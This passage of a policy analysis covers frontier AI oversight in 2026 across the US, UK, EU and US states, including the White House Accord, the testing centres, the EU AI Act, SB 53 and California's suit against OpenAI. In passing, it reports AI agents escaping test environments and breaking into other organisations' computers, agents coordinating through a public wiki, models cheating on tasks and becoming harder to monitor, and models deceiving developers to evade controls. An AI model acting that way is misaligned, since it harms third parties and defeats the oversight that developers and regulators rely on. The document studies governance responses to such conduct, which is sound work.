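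Some of the firms were asking for rules and the president was refusing them, which is almost the reverse of the situation in which a threat of regulation works. In the formal models, a company may want a law that also binds its rivals, yet decline to take the same precautions alone. The leaders' appeals fit that pattern, although OpenAI gave something up without a law when it cancelled Astra 6.1.

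### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Afterwards the White House published a one-page agreement that Trump had signed with leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

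Press reports refer to the same document as both the Accord and the Joint Commitment. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A separate executive order that day, announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This change explains the Accord's unusual title and the testing centre's later one.

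The agreement consists mainly of four promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces word for word.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and ensure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways | How much risk is too much |
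| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside assessment | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Who chooses the auditor, and whether outsiders see the results |
| Board committee | To oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | What happens if the committee and management disagree |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Their promises have no deadlines and omit the central promise of the Seoul commitments, to hold back a model if its risks are too high. A company can honour the Accord by detecting and fixing a problem, without saying what would make it hold back a model.

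In other respects the Accord goes further than some of the companies' safety frameworks, since it calls for independent audits and makes a board committee responsible for oversight. The outside assessment may require little new work from Anthropic, because METR was already reviewing its risk reports, but a company without such an arrangement would have more to do.

The Accord carries the president's signature but leaves compliance largely to the companies, and it will remain self-regulation until a public body starts checking. It does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it specifies no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain who would sit on it or how it would work. In November the administration had still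 not explained how it would supervise compliance, according to *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, an account of AP's reporting in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión.

The Accord does mention a possible law, in a sentence that begins "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. As a threat, this is much milder than the deadline and tribunal that British newspapers faced in 1990. The Accord sets no date and describes no failure that would lead to a law. The clause reads more like a forecast than a warning, because the Accord's next sentence commits the companies to the controls whether or not anyone requires them.

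Trump presented this restraint as deliberate. He told reporters that the developers had widely agreed on self-regulation, and that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Criminal investigators can act when someone commits a crime with AI, but usually only after the harm is done, and they do not inspect models before release. Trump said technology leaders were "outstanding people" when a reporter asked why they should be trusted to regulate themselves.

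Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in what each laboratory builds. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomed the framework in many ways but found that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

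Critics thought the terms were too lenient. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Before the lunch, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had predicted that the meeting would fail unless it produced real guardrails. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies heading for some of the largest stock-market flotations in history would put safety before their share price. The flotations could instead encourage oversight, since investors may also want outside auditors before they buy, but that pressure would come from the market and not from the government.

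### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the lunch, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to block it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports the exchange, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the same account from Warner's office.

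Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Such an objection shows that a bill lacks unanimous support, which very few contested bills have, but not that most senators oppose it. Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had used the same power to stop a bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, that required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions.

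Warner's bill faced bigger obstacles than Cruz. The House was away until after the November elections, so the bill could not have become law that week even if Cruz had stayed silent. Johnson had left the White House lunch without committing to any legislation and pointed to the companies' own statement of principles. Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes had found that modest schemes made people less inclined to seek strict rules. But Johnson had opposed hasty regulation before the lunch, so the Accord probably did not change his mind, though it gave him something to offer in place of a law.

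Cruz's objection also carried more weight than another senator's would have, because his committee would normally handle such a bill. He argued that Warner's version gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a federal law that also dealt with the growing patchwork of state rules. He was negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had reached a standstill. Warner had reservations about that bill too, telling Reuters (*'I'm not a doomer'*) that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they had happened.

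In October, the chance of a binding federal law before the election was close to zero. The chance over the following year was harder to judge. Warner promised to keep pushing, Hawley was calling for mandatory testing, and Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. But a law that might come much later is a weak incentive for companies that release several models a year. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main proposals.

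### The testing centre and the White House

After the change of terminology, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, the White House was already helping to run it when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May.

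In November two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* did not name the officials, to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The officials' account is consistent with the October report, which cited a White House official.

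The director who replaced Burns had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. In August members of Congress had begun asking why the centre no longer published reports, and OpenAI had called for more money and support for it. Its budget was $10 million a year. According to Karpf's *The Mythos Deferral*, Anthropic alone had committed $100 million in credits to a project that gave selected companies access to Mythos for defensive work.

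Some people thought a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. An overseer without legal powers needs powerful supporters, and companies may listen more carefully to a centre that can speak for the White House. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that leaving laboratories to police their own models weakens independent checks.

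Informal reporting makes that fear hard to test. If the centre had a legal mandate and published its assessments, outsiders could compare its findings with the government's response. The Bank of England also lacked a statute before 2009, but it published yearly grades, so anyone could ask why a weak payment system had not improved. The same AP report includes a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars and share the results with the public.

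### The year against the oversight cycle

The American measures of 2026 each contained some steps of the usual cycle of standards, assessment, pressure and follow-up.

| Measure | Standard | Who judges | What follows refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | The centre's tests | CAISI | No legal penalty |
| Voluntary review, June and August | Classified cyber benchmarks | Mainly the NSA | No legal penalty |
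| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Terms in a private letter | Commerce Department | Loss of foreign users |
| Accord, September | One page of general promises | The company and an outside evaluator | Nothing specified |
| Warner's bill, blocked in September | Technical standards from a new board | The board | Enforceable duties, had it passed |

Of these standards, only the Accord was available to the public in full after the government adopted it, and it is too general to grade a company against without further work. None of the measures produced a published grade for any developer's safety practices. The year's most detailed public assessments came from private bodies such as METR and the Future of Life Institute, which have no power to follow up on their criticisms.

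Karpf argues that soft law has worked best where governments could agree on something to measure. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dealt with concentrations of particular gases, and the Basel accords on banking dealt with capital ratios. When regulators in several countries welcomed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos that spring, Karpf objected that they had no such number for the model's safety and were relying on the company's own assessment. The August cyber tests could eventually supply a measure of hacking ability, but while the benchmark is classified, only the government and the developers it chooses to inform can use it.

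The companies had much more reason to fear sudden action by the administration than a new law. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter, and OpenAI limited its next release at the administration's request. By contrast, the president had promised never to stifle AI, the Speaker had promised no legislation, and the Senate could not agree on a bill. Developers also had to worry about investigations, lawsuits and public anger after the July break-ins, and these pressures may have influenced both the Accord and OpenAI's cancelled release.

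The executive branch can threaten firms quickly, but nothing requires its threats to promote safety. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department restricted the same company's models because a safeguard was too weak. The government thus pressed Anthropic to relax one safeguard and strengthen another, and no published standard covered either demand.

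## Comparison across jurisdictions: Britain, the European Union and American states

Other governments treat the companies that dealt with Washington in 2026 quite differently. Britain tests their models by agreement and has no law on frontier AI. The European Union has a voluntary code backed by a statute. California requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Since the companies and models are largely the same, any differences in conduct between jurisdictions might show what a law adds to a voluntary standard.

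### Testing by consent in Britain

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Under voluntary agreements, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let its researchers assess new models before public release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

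AISI publishes some of its findings. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes AISI research on models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task, which suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart also published joint test results for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But AISI does not certify models as safe, or grade companies on their safety practices the way the Bank of England graded payment systems. Its reports describe what a model can do, but not whether the developer follows its own framework.

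AISI also cannot make a developer hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. In November 2026, the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarised a House of Commons committee report that examined these limits. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model meets it.

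AISI's access depends on the American government as well as on the companies. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had barred foreign testing bodies from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, because an American company given contradictory orders by London and Washington would probably obey Washington.

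### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Companies that made those commitments had promised to be open about how they assessed risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played.

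Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the outside bodies that had tested its models. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing a model's safety report, and Google regarded the March version as experimental, so the company could argue that it had not broken its promise as written. The parliamentarians could answer that a report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for weeks.

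Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit but had no official procedure for deciding who was right. AISI could not order Google to publish sooner, and the dispute ended without a ruling or penalty. Even without new powers, an overseer could have narrowed the dispute by publishing the date and scope of each of its tests.

### The British bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year, while the government was drafting a bill, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, advised ministers in a report not to turn the testing institute into a regulator. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* lists policy staff from Microsoft and Meta and a co-founder of Anthropic among the report's contributors. The advice suited the companies,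 but it also had some merit, because developers may share more with scientists who cannot fine them.

By September 2026 the bill had still not appeared and showed no sign of progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ministers maintained the threat of regulation in interviews and speeches. When Reuters asked Narayan in August whether the government might regulate, he said that if regulation came to seem useful, "of course, we will look at it", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. In his October speech he went further, promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

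Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Its most concrete proposal was to consider adding reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses to a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords. Polo warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even this might apply only to operators of essential services that AI systems attack, not to the companies that build those systems.

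A threat loses force when a government keeps repeating it without acting. Suppose that in mid-2024 a developer thought ministers were equally likely to be serious or bluffing. If they were serious, there was a 50% chance each year that they would introduce a bill, and if they were bluffing, they never would. After two years without a bill, the developer should put the chance that they are serious at one in five. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 may have raised that chance again.

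Members of Parliament have tried to speed up legislation. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's ability to overpower or circumvent the British authorities. It had no government backing and therefore little chance of becoming law. The Commons committee asked for a broader AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. That bill would keep AISI as a scientific adviser and create a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block releases. Developers and testers would remain frank with each other only if the companies believed that AISI would not pass everything it saw to the regulator.

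### The EU's voluntary code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

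The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that such a company can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

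In the formal models, a firm accepts a voluntary standard to prevent a law. Here the law already existed, so companies signed the Code to get a more predictable and less burdensome way of complying with it.

Twenty-six companies initially signed the EU's AI Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, along with many smaller firms. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, claiming that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The AI Act still binds Meta, and it also binds the Chinese developers that have not signed if they supply their models in the EU.

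Signing does not reliably distinguish careful companies from careless ones. In the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, Mistral, which had signed the Code, got an F for its safety framework, while Meta, which had refused to sign, got a C-. The index covered the year when the duties applied but nobody could enforce them, so it cannot show how companies behave when they face a fine.

### The AI Office's powers

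The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, relied on persuasion during that first year. In spring 2026, European officials wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed.

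This threat had a set date, and the Commission could carry it out without a new vote in any parliament. Before that date, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Agence Europe reported. The company may have acted because the powers were approaching, but it also had other reasons to help Europeans defend their computers against the abilities it had just revealed.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained enforcement powers. As Christoph explains, it can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code. It can then require safeguards or, in an extreme case, take the model off the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

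The Commission can also accept a company's offer to reduce a risk and make that offer legally binding, which an overseer without legal powers cannot do. In return, the company can settle the case without a formal finding against it.

Persuasion remains the usual method. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies its first tool of choice and reserves the new powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Central banks with statutory powers described their own practice in similar terms in 2005.

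The AI Office used its legal powers to send its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

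### Incident reports and the reach of the AI Act

The break-ins by AI agents were a harder case for the EU. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site between May and July to leave answers and hints for one another. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

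The same month, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to qualify. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

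Companies and the Commission may also disagree about whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts therefore doubt that it applies to the break-ins, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the EU's enforcement powers do not cover the stage at which these accidents happened.

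In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how Europe was affected and what they had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within weeks. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their answers. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined any developer of general-purpose models under the Act.

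That is not especially slow. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers but fined nobody in the first year. But the AI Office has only a little over 40 people in its safety unit, and it also has to consider the American reaction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Even an overseer with statutory powers may hesitate to use them if another government threatens to retaliate, and companies will notice.

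### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California chose to enforce companies' own promises through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework covering subjects the law lists, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights, outside assessment and risks from using models inside the company.

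The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but then it has to follow them. If it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This removes the problem in Glachant's model, where a firm can sign any agreement and break it without a direct penalty.

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but the company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that fears penalties may write a vaguer framework, since a promise to "consider" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise of 20 days of it. The law therefore works best on companies that want to look careful and must make specific written commitments to do so.

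Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the law aims to prevent. One other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so a company could plausibly argue that it did not have to report a similar break-in.

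New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes that dropped this prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

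Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and it would require little that Anthropic was not already doing.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end the state experiments by passing a law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn but failed to attach an override to a defence bill.

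In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech describes the federal push against state laws as part of a wider pattern in which governments tighten their rules on digital technology and then loosen them. Paech says this pattern repeats the past two decades of financial regulation.

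Congress still had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers the month before, which makes a simple ban on state laws less likely, although they might accept an override in exchange for a strong federal standard. This uncertainty weakens the state laws a little, because a company has less reason to build a costly compliance system if Congress may soon replace the rules.

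### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

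California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, both under laws much older than frontier AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. It also calls the company a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes these claims and does not mention a claim under SB 53.

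Bonta's case relies heavily on the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the company had assured the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight. By the state's account, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court agrees that the assurances were deceptive, OpenAI's voluntary statements about safety will have had legal consequences without any law on AI.

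The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, whereas 80 violations of SB 53 could cost up to $80 million. A court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices under a court order. These remedies could matter far more to the company than the penalty.

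OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. A company that sees its disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may tell the next overseer less, especially one like AISI that has to rely on goodwill. A duty to report reduces this problem, because the company can then also be penalised for withholding information.

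### Law and company conduct

| | Britain | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No binding standard; companies' own frameworks | Legal duties, with a voluntary Code as one way to meet them | Companies' own frameworks, on subjects set by law |
| Information | By consent | On demand, including access to models | Published frameworks and compulsory incident reports |
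| Sanction | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Overseer | AI Security Institute | AI Office | State agencies and Attorneys General |

In the first half of 2026, Britain seems to have had much better access to new models than the EU, although its legal powers were the weakest of the jurisdictions compared here and the EU's, the strongest, were only months from taking effect. This suggests that legal powers were not what mattered most. Britain could offer developers a large team of experienced testers and close ties with the American government. Central banks gained influence over payment systems in the same way, through expertise and useful services.

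The law has most clearly affected what companies write down. Five large developers published fuller frameworks as European and American state deadlines approached, and OpenAI filed at least one formal incident report in Brussels. There is much less evidence that the law changed how companies ran their laboratories. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers, both companies had signed the EU's Code and SB 53 was in force. But the EU could not yet fine anyone, and SB 53 was only about six months old.

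### One model for every market

A developer usually trains a model once, tests it once and releases it in many countries. Suppose the AI Act leads a company to test a new model for 20 days instead of 10. British users get the better-tested model too, so a researcher who compared Britain with the EU would find no difference and might conclude that the law had failed. The studies of chemical companies had the same problem, because the threat affected members and non-members alike.

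Companies can sometimes withhold a product from one region, but it is hard to separate users precisely. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone. California's influence also extends beyond its residents because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. For example, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would affect the product everywhere.

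British ministers can therefore benefit from other governments' laws without passing their own. They can read the safety framework that a company writes to comply with EU or Californian law. But Britain cannot enforce that framework, and has no say if the EU or California weakens its rules.

Comparing the same company before and after a legal deadline would be more informative than comparing countries. The EU's rules allow another comparison, because models released before August 2025 generally do not have to comply until August 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A researcher could check whether a company documents and monitors its newer models better than its older ones. But newer models are usually more capable, and a company might monitor them more closely even without a law. California's revenue threshold allows a similar comparison between developers just above and below $500 million, but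 there are so few companies at the frontier that only one or two may fall on either side.

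## Legal analysis: mandates, limits on informal threats and proposals for a statute

No statute sets out the duties of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or of CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI. Ministers and officials set their mandates and can change them without asking a legislature. The lack of a statute matters even though neither body can give orders. A company can ask a court whether the law allows a regulator's order, but it can only guess who is behind a request it doubts and what will happen if it refuses.

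A mandate defines what the overseer may ask. Suppose an institute that normally tests finished models asks a developer how its staff use an unreleased one. The question is routine if the mandate covers internal use, but if the mandate's scope is unclear, the developer may suspect that ministers are gathering material for a bill and so say as little as possible.

The mandate also determines whose views count. Suppose a new model would help criminals break into hospital computers but would also help hospitals find the security flaws first. An overseer responsible only for security might ask for a month's delay, while one that also had to promote the national AI industry might ask for a week. Both could be acting in good faith, but without a written mandate the company cannot tell which test the overseer applied, and the hospitals have no right to a hearing.

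Someone must also be accountable for mistakes, whether an unnecessary delay that costs the company sales or a missed flaw that may hurt the public. When White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders could no longer spot either kind of mistake. A statute requiring CAISI to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details, would have made that instruction unlawful.

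An overseer without a statutory mandate has to define its own, as London's Takeover Panel did for almost forty years. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, a late-1980s case, the court observed that the Panel had to set its own terms of reference because it lacked a statutory base, and called it "part legislator, part court of interpretation, part consultant, part referee". The City's institutions tolerated this because they appointed the Panel's members, whereas AI developers have no comparable role in choosing the officials who test their models.

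### The case for agency threats

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defends regulators' use of threats in rapidly changing industries, although most legal writers treat such threats as a sign that normal rule-making has broken down. He argues that without threats, an agency facing a new technology must either make a binding rule based on poor information or do nothing. The rule will probably last a long time and may spend years in the courts. If the agency does nothing, the industry's practices will become fixed before the public has any say. A threat lets the agency state what conduct it wants and withdraw the demand if it turns out to be wrong. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where the facts are clearer.

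Wu's main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company signed a settlement and paid $15,000 within a month.

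Powell's agency could at least try to write a rule, but an overseer without powers depends on legislators to carry out its threats. The legal scholar Guy Halfteck made a similar case for legislators' threats in 2008. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) cites his view that such threats make bargaining cheaper and may produce better measures than formal regulation. A company that wants to avoid a law has a reason to explain which safeguards are practical, and legislators drafting alone might not find that out.

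Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of an uncertain industry. A rule written in spring 2026 would probably have missed the danger that became obvious in July, when AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company. Informal pressure could also end quickly. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government dropped the restriction within weeks, whereas a statute might have kept it in place for years.

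But Wu defends threats that specify what a company should do. In May 2026, the press reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. Developers could tell from these reports that officials were worried, but not what would satisfy them.

### Notice, reasons and review

Jerry Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, calls Wu's argument both wrong and dangerous in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014). He says Wu offers a false choice, because an agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. This is a good answer for the FCC, which had legal powers to investigate, but a weaker one for CAISI, which needed each developer's permission to learn anything. Such an overseer would need a law giving it access to information before it could follow Brito's advice.

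Brito also doubts that threats do little harm. If a threat changes what companies do, a mistaken threat does damage, and an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. Because threats are easy to make, officials may make more of them. If a mistaken rule costs an industry 100 and a mistaken threat costs it 40, three mistaken threats cost it 120, which is more than one mistaken rule.

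The target of a threat may also have no way to challenge it in court. Brito cites the warning letters that the US Food and Drug Administration sends to companies it suspects of breaking its rules. Courts have generally refused to hear challenges to these letters because the agency has not yet made a final decision. But the agency has sometimes advised government buyers to avoid the company in the meantime, so the company may have to give in without any court review.

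Another danger is that agencies can use threats to evade limits set by Congress. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to enforce the policy that grew out of Powell's speech, so Madison River had paid to settle a complaint that the agency probably could not have won. Wu himself lists such threats among those that regulators should presume to be abusive, and Brito points out that Powell's threat, Wu's favourite example, seems to be one of them.

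Brito's longest case concerns Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets that a Brooklyn start-up began selling as a desk toy in 2009. The company labelled them for ages 13 and over. That August a new standard raised the minimum age to 14, and the following March the Consumer Product Safety Commission objected to the label. The company removed it, added warnings to keep the magnets away from all children and cooperated on a recall. According to Brito, the commission's threats still drove the company out of business. The case is less one-sided than Brito suggests, because children had swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines, and an agency that waited for a full rule-making would have left the magnets on sale.

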